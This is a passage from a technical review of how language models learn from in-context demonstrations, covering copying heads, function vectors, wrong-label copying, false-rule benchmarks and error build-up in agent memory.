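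Han and colleagues acknowledge two findings that their account does not explain. The first is that language models' answers depend on the order of the demonstrations, although a weighted average should not. The encodings that Cho and colleagues measured may explain this, because a weighted average would depend on order if the model's similarity measure included position as well as meaning. The second finding, that random labels often do little harm, is harder to explain, because averaging random labels gives a random answer however well the weights reflect similarity. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that models also rely on knowledge from training, which would make kernel regression only part of the explanation.

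### Copying tokens and copying concepts

A copying head can copy more than a single token. A model may split "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) shows that some heads copy such a word one token at a time, while others copy its meaning as a whole. When the word is about to recur, the first kind attends to "window", the next token to write. The second kind attends to "ane", because models tend to gather the meaning of a word at its last token.

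The researchers identified the two kinds of head by inserting each head's output from a prompt with repeated text into a prompt without it. A token-copying head made the next random token more likely. When the next word had several tokens, a concept-copying head made the word's second token more likely, which suggests that it transferred more than the next token.

They then disabled each kind of head in four models with about seven or eight billion weights. The models had to read a list of ten words and continue a second list with translations, synonyms or exact copies. Without the main concept-copying heads, the models got worse at translation and synonyms but not at exact copying. Without the main token-copying heads, they could no longer repeat nonsense, but they still translated well and copied English words. The token-copying results were less clear in one model, Pythia-6.9b.

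When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token-copying heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the models paraphrased it. One model rewrote a loop in some computer code as a shorter version that did the same thing. A model that loses exact copying can therefore still reproduce the meaning of what it has read.

The concept-copying heads are the clearer example of the fuzzy version, because they can find a word in one language and supply its meaning in another. The distinction between concept copying and exact copying matters less for labels such as "great", which are usually single tokens. With single-token words, disabling the concept-copying heads still hurt translation more than it hurt exact copying, but by a smaller margin. A model may be able to reproduce a one-word label using either kind of copying.

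### Heads that represent the task

A model could also infer the task from the whole prompt instead of copying a label. In 2023, two research groups proposed a mechanism for this. They found that the outputs of certain heads form a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's computation can make it produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no antonym examples.

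In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion weights. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then replaced the head's output with this average on prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The average contains nothing specific to the new query, so later layers have to combine it with the query to produce an answer.

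Induction heads and function vector heads barely overlapped. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both measures, and in the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. However, the measures are correlated. Function vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing the top induction heads can also remove some of the task representation.

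Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each one's output with its average across tasks. In the first test, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads did the most. But when they left the top function vector heads in place, removing the remaining induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as removing random heads. In the reverse test, removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of harm. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

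Much of the apparent disagreement between these findings and those of Olsson and colleagues comes from using different measures. When Yin and Steinhardt also compared predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Exact copying can therefore be important for predicting ordinary text but unimportant for learning a task from demonstrations.

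The comparison is strong evidence that heads specialised in exact copying are not the main source of few-shot accuracy in models with one to seven billion weights. It is much weaker evidence about copying from similar examples, because Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. A head that matches reviews by sentiment and copies their labels might score poorly on that test. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao found that disabling the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores increased the correct label's lead by about one nat. Those heads had been suppressing the ones that retrieved labels by class.

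Whichever heads remain, copying a label cannot produce an answer that does not appear in the prompt, as with most antonyms. We therefore cannot infer from an average over 19 different tasks what share of classification depends on copying.

Function vectors and copying can also contribute to the same answer. Feucht and colleagues transplanted the outputs of concept-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt with a different word. The model then produced the word from the first prompt, but in Chinese. Transplanting the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. The two sets of heads overlap, however, and in both Llama models they tested, the strongest concept-copying head was also the strongest function vector head.

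Function vector heads may also develop from induction heads. In the seven Pythia models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that exact copying is a stepping stone to representing tasks, but they have not tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

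### Why attention weights do not establish a cause

The demonstration with the most weight in an attention map did not necessarily determine the answer. A large weight contributes little if the value vector is very short, as happens with attention sinks. Feucht and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector.

This correction is still not enough, because later layers may not use a head's output, or may use it in different ways. Gao and Gao found a group of heads that contributed to the answer when the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food". With arbitrary labels, the same heads attended in the same way, but disabling them hardly changed the answer. A head can also make a label less likely, like the heads that counteract the most recent label. An attention map alone would not distinguish these cases.

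The position a head attends to can also be misleading, because in the upper layers the vector at a label token contains information that heads in earlier layers brought there, possibly from other demonstrations. When a head attends to the label "terrible", the model may therefore be using more than the review just before it.

A better test is to change one demonstration, check whether the answer changes, and then transplant the output of particular heads to see how much of the change passes through them. When Gao and Gao did this in Qwen3-4B, twenty retrieval heads carried about 60% of the effect of changing a demonstration's class. This is evidence that those heads play a causal role, which their attention weights could not provide.

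The results of disabling heads can also be misleading. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* notes that the effects of removing several heads do not simply add up, since one head may compensate for the loss of another. A head may therefore normally contribute even if removing it has little effect. In small models, removing most of the other heads even increased measured in-context learning. A likely reason is that the damage made ordinary prediction worse, leaving more tokens that the context could help predict.

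The effect of disabling a head also depends on what replaces its output. Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified were sufficient by replacing the output of every other head at the query. When they used averages from ordinary text as replacements, the model no longer favored the correct label, and keeping the identified heads intact worked no better than keeping a random set. When they took the replacements from other prompts of the same kind, a slightly larger set of identified heads preserved about 60% of the correct label's lead, while random sets preserved little or none.

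## When the closest example carries a wrong answer

Lyu and colleagues tested how readily language models copy a wrong label by including the query itself as one of the demonstrations in the prompt, with either the correct or the wrong label. They tested GPT-J and the open-weight, 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX on queries from CR, a set of product reviews with two possible labels. The table shows how often the answer matched the label on the copy.

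| Model | Copy has the correct label | Copy has the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 94.2% | 81.7% |

GPT-J therefore classified only 26.1% of the reviews correctly when the copy had the wrong label. With sixteen correctly labelled demonstrations drawn at random, it got about 84% right. Both models followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, so they did not rely on the copy alone.

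These figures come from the channel method, an unusual way of getting an answer in which the prompt puts each label before its review. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the query's text after each possible label, then choose the label that gives the highest probability. The results therefore show that both models had linked the text of the review to the label before it. The label-copying heads in the previous section work in the opposite direction, from a review to the label after it, so ordinary prompting might give a different rate of copying.

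Exact copies are rare in practice, so Lyu and colleagues also tested reviews that were only similar to the query. They gave GPT-J sixteen demonstrations from three sets of reviews, with either correct or random labels. Correct and random labels gave similar accuracy when they drew the demonstrations at random, but random labels did significantly worse when they chose the sixteen reviews most similar to the query.

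### Two ways to weaken the copying

Lyu and colleagues wanted to build demonstrations without labelled data. They first searched a large collection of ordinary text for the sentences most similar to the query and gave each a random label. Demonstrations can help even with random labels, but these are so similar to the query that copying their labels does harm. On the CR reviews, GPT-J scored 62.1% with these demonstrations and 73.2% with none.

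Their method, Z-ICL, replaces each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the source text, which usually has a similar subject and style but is less similar to the query. It also labels the demonstrations with synonyms of the answer choices. The prompt uses "good" and "bad", while the model has to choose between "great" and "terrible", so copying the exact word no longer produces a valid answer. Copying might still have some effect, since the concept-copying heads that Feucht and colleagues found can pass on a word's meaning instead of the word itself.

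The table gives average scores on the six datasets whose subject matter the text collection covered.

| Demonstrations | GPT-J, channel | GPT-J, ordinary | GPT-NeoX, channel | GPT-NeoX, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.8% | 43.7% | 42.8% |
| Nearest sentences, random labels | 58.5% | 59.9% | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| Z-ICL | 65.8% | 61.6% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Training examples, correct labels | 67.9% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 64.4% |

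Z-ICL did better than prompts built from the nearest sentences in all four settings and nearly matched prompts with real labelled examples, although all its own labels were random. But GPT-3 with ordinary prompting did not improve, averaging 72.7% on four of these datasets both with Z-ICL and with no demonstrations.

Several further comparisons suggest that the improvement over using the nearest sentences came from less copying. Unrelated words worked better as labels than the original ones, and synonyms worked better still. Synonyms helped most when the demonstrations were the nearest sentences and least when they were the adjacent ones, as one would expect if synonyms and adjacent sentences both reduce copying. Lyu and colleagues also disabled the attention heads most responsible for copying. This improved every version of the method, helping the nearest sentences most and the adjacent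 ones least.

Both changes would also weaken the influence of a close example with a correct label. They suit a prompt full of random labels, but could do more harm than good when most of the examples are reliable.

### Why random labels often do little harm

These results seem to contradict Min and colleagues, who found that random labels usually lowered a model's performance by no more than five percentage points. In their tests with every label wrong, MetaICL, which is GPT-2 with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification tasks. GPT-J was more sensitive and lost nearly 10% on classification, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

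The weighted average of labels explains how both findings can be true. Suppose a prompt contains sixteen demonstrations, none especially similar to the query, so each gets one sixteenth of the attention. If the labels are +1 or −1 at random, their average is typically about 0.25 away from zero. This is a weak signal, and what the model learned in training about praise and complaints can easily outweigh it.

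Now suppose one demonstration is a near-duplicate, with a similarity 0.3 higher than the rest. At a sharpness of 10, it gets about 20 times as much weight as any other demonstration and 57% of the total. Its label determines the sign of the average, whatever the other fifteen labels are. So a wrong label that would add only a little noise on an unrelated example can strongly favor the wrong answer on a near-duplicate.

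Testing with random labels also makes a wrong label look less harmful than it can be. In a task with two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so a model that only copied the nearest example's label would still be right half the time. In the test with an identical review, GPT-J was right much less than half the time.

*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) independently supports this explanation. In its experiments, randomising the labels of demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query significantly reduced performance on almost all the datasets.

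Other researchers have qualified the original finding even for prompts without close matches. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that the effect of correct labels varies widely with the experimental set-up, and that the wordiness of the prompt template and the size of the model are important factors. An average over many models and datasets can therefore hide cases where correct labels matter a great deal.

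Consistently reversing labels is a stronger test than randomising them, because it gives the model a definite wrong pattern to follow. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compares ordinary and reversed labels in LLaMA and Falcon models, repeating each test 100 times. When a model could do a task better than chance with ordinary labels, reversing them usually made its performance significantly worse.

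Whether following reversed labels counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) treats it as a success and measures how often a model gives the reversed label. It covers state-space models, which process text without attention, and hybrids that combine state-space layers with attention. All of them learned the reversed labels on tasks that required understanding a text. In an earlier test, two of the models, Zamba2-1.2B and Mamba2-1.3B, had done only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones. So a model that seems to ignore labels when they agree with what it already knows can still follow them when they establish a new pattern.

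### Where false labels take hold

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, followed the effect of wrong labels through the layers of 11 open-weight models, using 14 text-classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations. In their main test, they replaced each class's label with another class's throughout the prompt. All the sports articles might be labeled "business", and all the business articles "science".

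With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with these labels than with correct ones. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and prompts in which half the labels were correct lowered it by 12. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J gave the particular wrong label that the prompt assigned to the query's class twice as often by 40 demonstrations as at the start, so it was not simply becoming confused.

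To see when this happened, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the vectors at earlier layers to get a provisional prediction from each. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong labels until about layer 13, then rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. In each of the other models, accuracy with the two kinds of prompt also diverged, at nearly the same layer for every dataset.

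The researchers then disabled parts of GPT-J after layer 16.

| Disabled after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Disabling only the late attention heads helped almost as much as disabling both kinds of component in the late layers, so the heads caused nearly all of the accuracy loss there. The table only partly supports Halawi and colleagues' suggestion that the model has the right answer partway through and then overwrites it with the copied one. With both kinds of component disabled, accuracy with wrong labels was still 16 points lower than with correct labels, so more than half of the loss had occurred by layer 16. Removing the late layers also helped much less in GPT-NeoX, where it raised accuracy with wrong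 labels from 45.2% to 46.1%.

Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to labels, particularly those that follow inputs of the same class as the query, and called them false induction heads. Removing five of them, about 1% of all heads, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9%, with almost no effect on accuracy with correct labels. Lyu and colleagues used the same technique to disable the copying heads in their experiments.

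False induction heads select examples by class, like the retrieval heads that Gao and Gao found. In these prompts, every demonstration of a class had the same wrong label, so copying from the closest one would give the same answer as voting among all of them. The experiment shows which parts of the network spread a false label, but not whether one close example would be enough to mislead the model.

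### False rules in recent models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and more capable models might be better at rejecting false demonstrations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Misleads* with a benchmark, FakeContext-Bench. It contains 3,500 questions in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science, with five questions for each of 700 false theories. About 200 of the theories are pseudoscience found on the internet, and the researchers invented the rest in the same style.

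In one example, the user claims to have developed a theory of "motion force" that applies to real objects. The theory says that the average net force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. Three demonstrations apply this formula and give the answers 6, 6 and 35. The prompt then asks for the actual average net force on a real object with a mass of 4 kg that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false formula gives

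$$\frac{4 \times 18}{3} = 24 \text{ newtons},$$

while the correct one uses the change in velocity and gives

$$\frac{4 \times (18 - 12)}{3} = 8 \text{ newtons}.$$

The prompt never states that the theory is false. The model has to detect that it is someone's personal theory and that the question is about a real object. The main measure, the reality rate, is the percentage of true answers among responses that give either the true answer or the false rule's answer.

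| Model | True answer | Answer from the false rule | Neither | Reality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer more often than the false one. A computer program classified the responses, and it may have slightly undercounted the true answers. When a human checked 100 difficult cases in which both answers appeared, the program's labels matched the human's for all 43 responses that settled on the false answer, but for only 47 of the 54 that settled on the true one.

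The researchers measured the effect of model size in Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. They compared the reality rate with performance on ICLEval, a general test of in-context learning in which the demonstrations are valid.

| Model | ICLEval | Reality rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7% | 27.5% |
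| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% | 24.1% |

Larger models were much better at in-context learning but no better at resisting a false rule. Resistance was almost the same at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights and declined only in the largest model, so the overall trend towards worse resistance that Li, Liu and colleagues describe seems too strong a claim.

The demonstrations misled these models more than the user's claims did. Removing the demonstrations raised the reality rate by an average of 30 points, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 8. Removing both raised it by 44, to roughly 70%. The models would therefore have given some of the wrong answers without any misleading context, perhaps because the false theories include mistakes that the models tend to make anyway.

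In FakeContext-Bench, every demonstration in a prompt follows the same false rule, so the benchmark tests whether a model follows its demonstrations in general, not whether it follows the nearest one. In the force example, copying any single demonstration's answer would give 6 or 35, which would count as neither the true answer nor the false rule's answer. To reach 24, a model has to work out the false formula and apply it to new numbers. A test of nearest-neighbour copying would need one close demonstration with a false answer among others with true answers.

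Training a model to learn better from its context can make it easier to mislead. The researchers tried two existing methods: MetaICL, which trains a model on many tasks presented as demonstrations, and symbol tuning, which replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that the model has to rely on the demonstrations. They also developed J-ICL, which trains on pairs of prompts with the same question and the same correct answer. In one pair, the question is how often a letter occurs in a sentence. One prompt has demonstrations with correct counts, while the other has demonstrations with every count one too high and a note that this is a private proposal that has not replaced ordinary counting.

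| Training | Qwen3-14B: ICLEval | Qwen3-14B: reality rate | Llama 3.1 8B: ICLEval | Llama 3.1 8B: reality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.3% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| MetaICL | 74.0% | 22.3% | 68.0% | 4.3% |
| Symbol tuning | 77.2% | 8.3% | 64.7% | 20.3% |
| J-ICL | 78.4% | 36.9% | 69.3% | 43.3% |

MetaICL was almost unaffected by random labels in Min and colleagues' experiments, but here it made models more likely to follow false demonstrations. The experiments used different base models, but also different kinds of demonstrations. Random labels contain no rule to learn, whereas the false theories are consistent, so a model that is better at finding rules will also be better at finding a false one.

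J-ICL improved both measures in these two models, but Qwen3-4B became no more resistant. Even in the best result, false answers were more common than true ones. Increasing the share of misleading prompts in Qwen3-4B's training from 40% to 60% raised its reality rate by 7 points but lowered its ICLEval score by 10 points.

One worry about J-ICL is that a model might learn to reject any rule that the prompt describes as private. To test this, the researchers used two versions of the prompt. Both stated that the demonstrated rule applied to the question, but one described the rule as private and the other as official. The trained model gave the same answer to both versions in 97% of cases, which is evidence against this shortcut.

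### Agents that copy their own mistakes

In the tests so far, researchers planted the false demonstrations. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, can also create them itself. Many agents store records of their past runs. When a new task arrives, a retrieval system finds the records of the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the prompt as demonstrations. If the closest record contains a wrong answer, the agent may repeat the mistake and store the new run as another example to copy.

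In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in three agents, mostly using the language model GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records and retrieves four past runs. Another predicts the path of a self-driving car and retrieves one. The third identifies types of attack on networked devices and retrieves three.

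As the agents' memories grew, the retrieved tasks became more similar to the current ones, and the agents' outputs became more similar to the stored outputs. The same pattern appeared with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Xiong and colleagues call it experience-following. By itself, this correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

A comparison using the driving agent is more convincing. The researchers kept the same retrieved records but replaced each stored path with the true one, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored all its runs, it fell further behind this error-free version over time. At the start, the two versions differed only in the content of their records, so errors in the stored answers must have affected the new ones. Because the agent is given only one past run at a time, this comparison comes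 closest in the study to testing copying from one neighbour.

The identical-review test can be used to illustrate how the errors might accumulate. Suppose that each new task retrieves one earlier run of the same task, and that an agent makes errors at GPT-J's rates, 9.2% of the time if the record is correct and 73.9% if it is wrong. The memory contains only correct records at first, and each round of tasks retrieves records from the round before. If the agent stores everything, its error rate is 9.2% in the first round, 15.2% in the second and 19.0% in the third. It settles at the rate $p$ for which

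$$p = 0.092\,(1-p) + 0.739\,p,$$

which is 26%. If the agent stored only correct runs, the rate would stay at 9.2%. Real agents retrieve tasks that are merely similar, but the calculation shows how a small error rate can grow although the model itself has not changed.

Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which runs to store. The last row of the table adds a rule for deleting records.

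| Runs kept in memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All runs | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agree with the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records with a poor history | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing every run was worse than storing no new runs, most clearly in the driving agent, where success fell from 40.5% to 32.5%. Storing only runs whose output matched the known correct answer worked much better. The researchers used this rule to simulate careful human checking, but a real reviewer would miss some errors, so these gains are probably an upper limit.

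The deletion rule removes a record if the agent has used it several times and performed poorly on average. This can catch errors that passed the first check. It can also remove correct records that mislead the agent because the new tasks only look similar to the recorded ones.

The rule needs a reliable judge. When a language model decided which examples to keep, deletion reduced accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The model sometimes gave good runs low marks, so the agent lost useful examples.

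Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved was safer but helped less. For the hospital agent with the strict check, it cut the memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Using both deletion rules left 248 records and an accuracy of 42.9%, so a small collection of good examples worked better than a large one.

### Errors in stored summaries

Some agents also store lessons from their runs, such as rules, summaries and general strategies. A lesson is shorter than the full record of a run and can apply to more tasks, but a mistake from one run may become general advice.

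Deleting a faulty lesson may not get rid of the mistake. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction:

1. An agent draws a faulty rule from its past runs and stores it.
2. The rule leads the agent to take a wrong action in a later task.
3. The agent stores a record of that task, including the wrong action.
4. When it next looks for lessons in its records, it draws the same faulty rule again.

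After the third step, the error can return even if someone has deleted the original rule. The cycle does not require the agent to copy an answer from a similar task, so removing near-duplicates from the prompt would not necessarily break it.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores the runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either uses them directly or asks a language model to draw advice from them. The advice can describe successful actions, outline a general strategy or warn against earlier mistakes. The agent discards the advice after the task.

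To choose among these options, the method looks at up to ten similar past tasks. It estimates how well each option worked from

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the sum covers the past tasks that used the option, $r_i$ is the result with a small deduction for the cost of writing advice, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar and more recent tasks. This is the same kind of weighted average as attention over labelled demonstrations. The method also gives a bonus to options it has tried less often. If the past tasks have an average similarity below 0.7, it ignores them and uses the option that has worked best overall.

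Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three open-weight language models. The agents went through ten rounds of tasks and memory updates before the final test on new tasks. The table gives the average success rate over all nine combinations of model and task set.

| What the agent stores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Runs and outcomes, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
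| Runs and outcomes only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Runs, outcomes and lessons | 49.3% |

Anti-Persistence beat storing only runs in all nine combinations and used the fewest language model calls on average. Adding stored lessons to the runs usually made the agents worse.

A more direct comparison let agents write the same kinds of advice but varied whether they kept it for later tasks.

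| Model and task | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice helped in all four cases, by 3 to 28 points. This is good evidence that keeping it did harm in these settings, but not that the harm came from copying errors. Old advice might also have done harm by taking up space in the prompt, or by suiting the new tasks poorly without being wrong.

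The evidence for error reproduction is only correlational. Wang and colleagues marked a lesson as faulty if it was associated with lower success on later tasks, and found links between earlier marked lessons and new ones. A group of difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because it would lower success and lead to similar lessons each time.

Anti-Persistence also leaves part of the cycle in place, because temporary advice can still lead to a wrong action, which the agent then stores. The method limits the damage by recording whether each run succeeded, drawing strategies only from successful runs, and using failed ones mainly as warnings. A wrong answer in memory can therefore be useful if it is marked as wrong, but this depends on an accurate record of success, which the simulated tasks supplied.

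## When the closest example is correct but the query needs another answer

Copying can also fail when every label in the prompt is correct. If a solved example resembles the query but differs in the one feature that decides the answer, copying its label gives the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues isolate this failure with a test that uses made-up words.

### One prompt, two answers

One of their prompts contains fourteen solved lines in shuffled order. The table groups them by what they describe.

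| Description | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|
| small | berb-ek, plaind-ek |
| big | stoosh-an, crood-an |
| one | glon-lu, fooz-lu |
| many | pliv-dor, bouz-dor |
| small one | kraix-ek-lu, plut-ek-lu |
| big one | lask-an-lu, twix-an-lu |
| big many | swoov-an-dor, doot-an-dor |
| small many | none |

The last line asks for the word for "small many glev". According to the definitions, it is *glev-ek-dor*. The closest examples are the two for "small one", and copying their endings gives *glev-ek-lu*.

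To compare the two answers, write $p_r$ for the probability that the model assigns to the correct word and $p_c$ for the probability of the copied one. The main measure is

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}.$$

A P(copy) of 0.8 means the copied word is four times as likely as the correct one. The measure ignores all other words, so a model can have a high P(copy) and still rarely write the copied word. Yang and colleagues therefore add two stricter tests. In one, the correct word has to be the most likely of the four possible combinations of endings, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the other, the model has to write the word without being given any candidates.

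A blocking test shows which part of the prompt determines the preference. The researchers prevent the position where the answer begins from attending to certain tokens, but leave those tokens in the prompt. They then measure the change in the correct word's lead, $m = \log p_r - \log p_c$. In the example, they would block either the ending *-lu* in the two closest lines or the word "many" in the request, and compare the sizes of the two changes:

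$$D = |\Delta m_{\text{closest ending}}| - |\Delta m_{\text{requested value}}|.$$

A positive D means the closest example's ending has more control over the answer than the requested value does, and a negative D means it has less.

### Which models copy

Yang and colleagues sorted 17 open-weight models by P(copy), using 320 prompts. Six scored at least 0.70 and eight scored at most 0.30, with three in between.

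| Family | P(copy), from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.91 (410M), 0.75 (1.4B), 0.73 (2.8B), 0.83 (6.9B), 0.80 (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 (0.5B), 0.49 (1.5B), 0.10 (3B), 0.02 (7B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 (0.6B), 0.09 (1.7B), 0.01 (4B), 0.00 (8B) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.58 (1B), 0.21 (7B), 0.16 (13B) |
| Gemma-3 | 0.09 (4B) |

Larger models copied less in the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, but size does not explain the overall split between models. Pythia-12B preferred the copied word, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, strongly preferred the correct one. The Pythia models trained on only about 300 billion tokens, which may be part of the reason. But long training isn't enough to prevent this, since OLMoE-1B-7B still preferred the copied word after five trillion tokens.

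The six models with a high P(copy) wrote the correct word on at most 5% of prompts, compared with 30% to 93% for the eight with a low P(copy). They did not always write the copied word instead. Pythia-12B wrote it on 47% of prompts, but Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote it on only 7% and usually stopped after one ending. Qwen2.5-0.5B's P(copy) of 0.86 measures its preference for the copied word over the correct one, although it seldom wrote either.

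The blocking test supports the idea that the preference comes from the closest example. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking that example's ending changed the correct word's average lead from −2.1 to +2.6 nats, so the model favoured the correct word. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the requested value lowered the lead from +8.9 to −1.5 nats, so the model stopped favouring the correct word. The size of the effects in the Pythia models depended on numerical precision, but blocking the closest ending always had the larger effect.

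Deleting lines gave a similar result. Removing the two closest lines raised the correct word's lead in Pythia-2.8B by 3.3 nats, enough to make that word the preferred answer. Removing two unrelated lines changed the lead by only 0.05 nats.

The Pythia models could use the request to choose among combinations already in the prompt, but they could rarely build a new one. The researchers transplanted the internal state at the word for the requested value from a prompt that asked for one value into a prompt that asked for the other, for example from "many" to "one". When the prompt already showed the combination now requested, three Pythia models wrote the right word 59% to 69% of the time. When it did not, they succeeded at most 8% of the time, while Qwen3-8B succeeded 91% of the time.

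Two further versions of the test make it less clear that the models copy the "closest" example. When arbitrary codes replaced the word endings, the models kept the same order, but P(copy) in Pythia-2.8B fell to 0.38, so that model now slightly favoured the correct answer. The other version used real nouns from Southern Quechua, whose endings mark the possessor and the grammatical case. The models did not consistently prefer the example that shared the possessor over the one that shared the case. They seemed to favour any combination already in the prompt, which is weaker evidence for copying from a single nearest neighbour.

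The Quechua test also showed that a model can fail to combine endings because of how it splits words into tokens. When each ending was a separate token, four Qwen models ranked the correct word first on at least 83% of prompts. In standard spelling, where the end of a noun often merges into one token with the ending after it, only two of the ten models tested did so on more than 10%.

### When the preference changes during training

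The developers of OLMo-2-7B published copies of the model from many points in its training, so Yang and colleagues could date each step. Most of the dates below come from curves fitted to the results, but the date for the change of control is the interval between two published copies.

| Ability | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Begins the answer with the requested made-up word (over 85% of prompts) | 11 billion |
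| Gives the right ending for the first feature alone (70%) | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt shows (50%) | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second feature alone (70%) | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains more control than the closest ending | 336 to 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance (25%) | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination (15%) | 3.6 trillion |

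With a second set of prompts, the change of control occurred in the same interval, and accuracy rose above chance at 1.8 trillion tokens. Measuring only accuracy would therefore have missed the change for about a trillion tokens after the model began to rely more on the request.

Part of this delay comes from the stricter test, which requires the correct word to rank first. By 630 billion tokens, the correct word was about as likely as the copied one, but it also had to be more likely than two other combinations. One of them, *glev-an-dor* in the example, repeats the endings of another demonstration. Even at 3.9 trillion tokens, the last point in the table, the model wrote the missing word on only 17% of prompts. The released version, after further training, did so on 30%.

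The delay did not appear in the version with codes. Accuracy passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, and the requested value first gained more control at 168 billion. These points are too close together to say which change came first.

Yang and colleagues followed 16 other training runs. Counting OLMo-2-7B, seven runs ended with accuracy above chance. The table shows the first published checkpoint in which each change appeared.

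| Training run | Requested value has more control | Accuracy above chance | Departure from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion | None |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | None |
| Comma-v0.1-1T | 545 billion | 818 billion | None |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | Control briefly returned to the closest ending |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion | The closest ending later regained much of its effect |
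| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion | Control kept changing until 2.3 trillion |
| Marin-8B | By 2.7 trillion | By 2.7 trillion | Both changes came before the first published copy |

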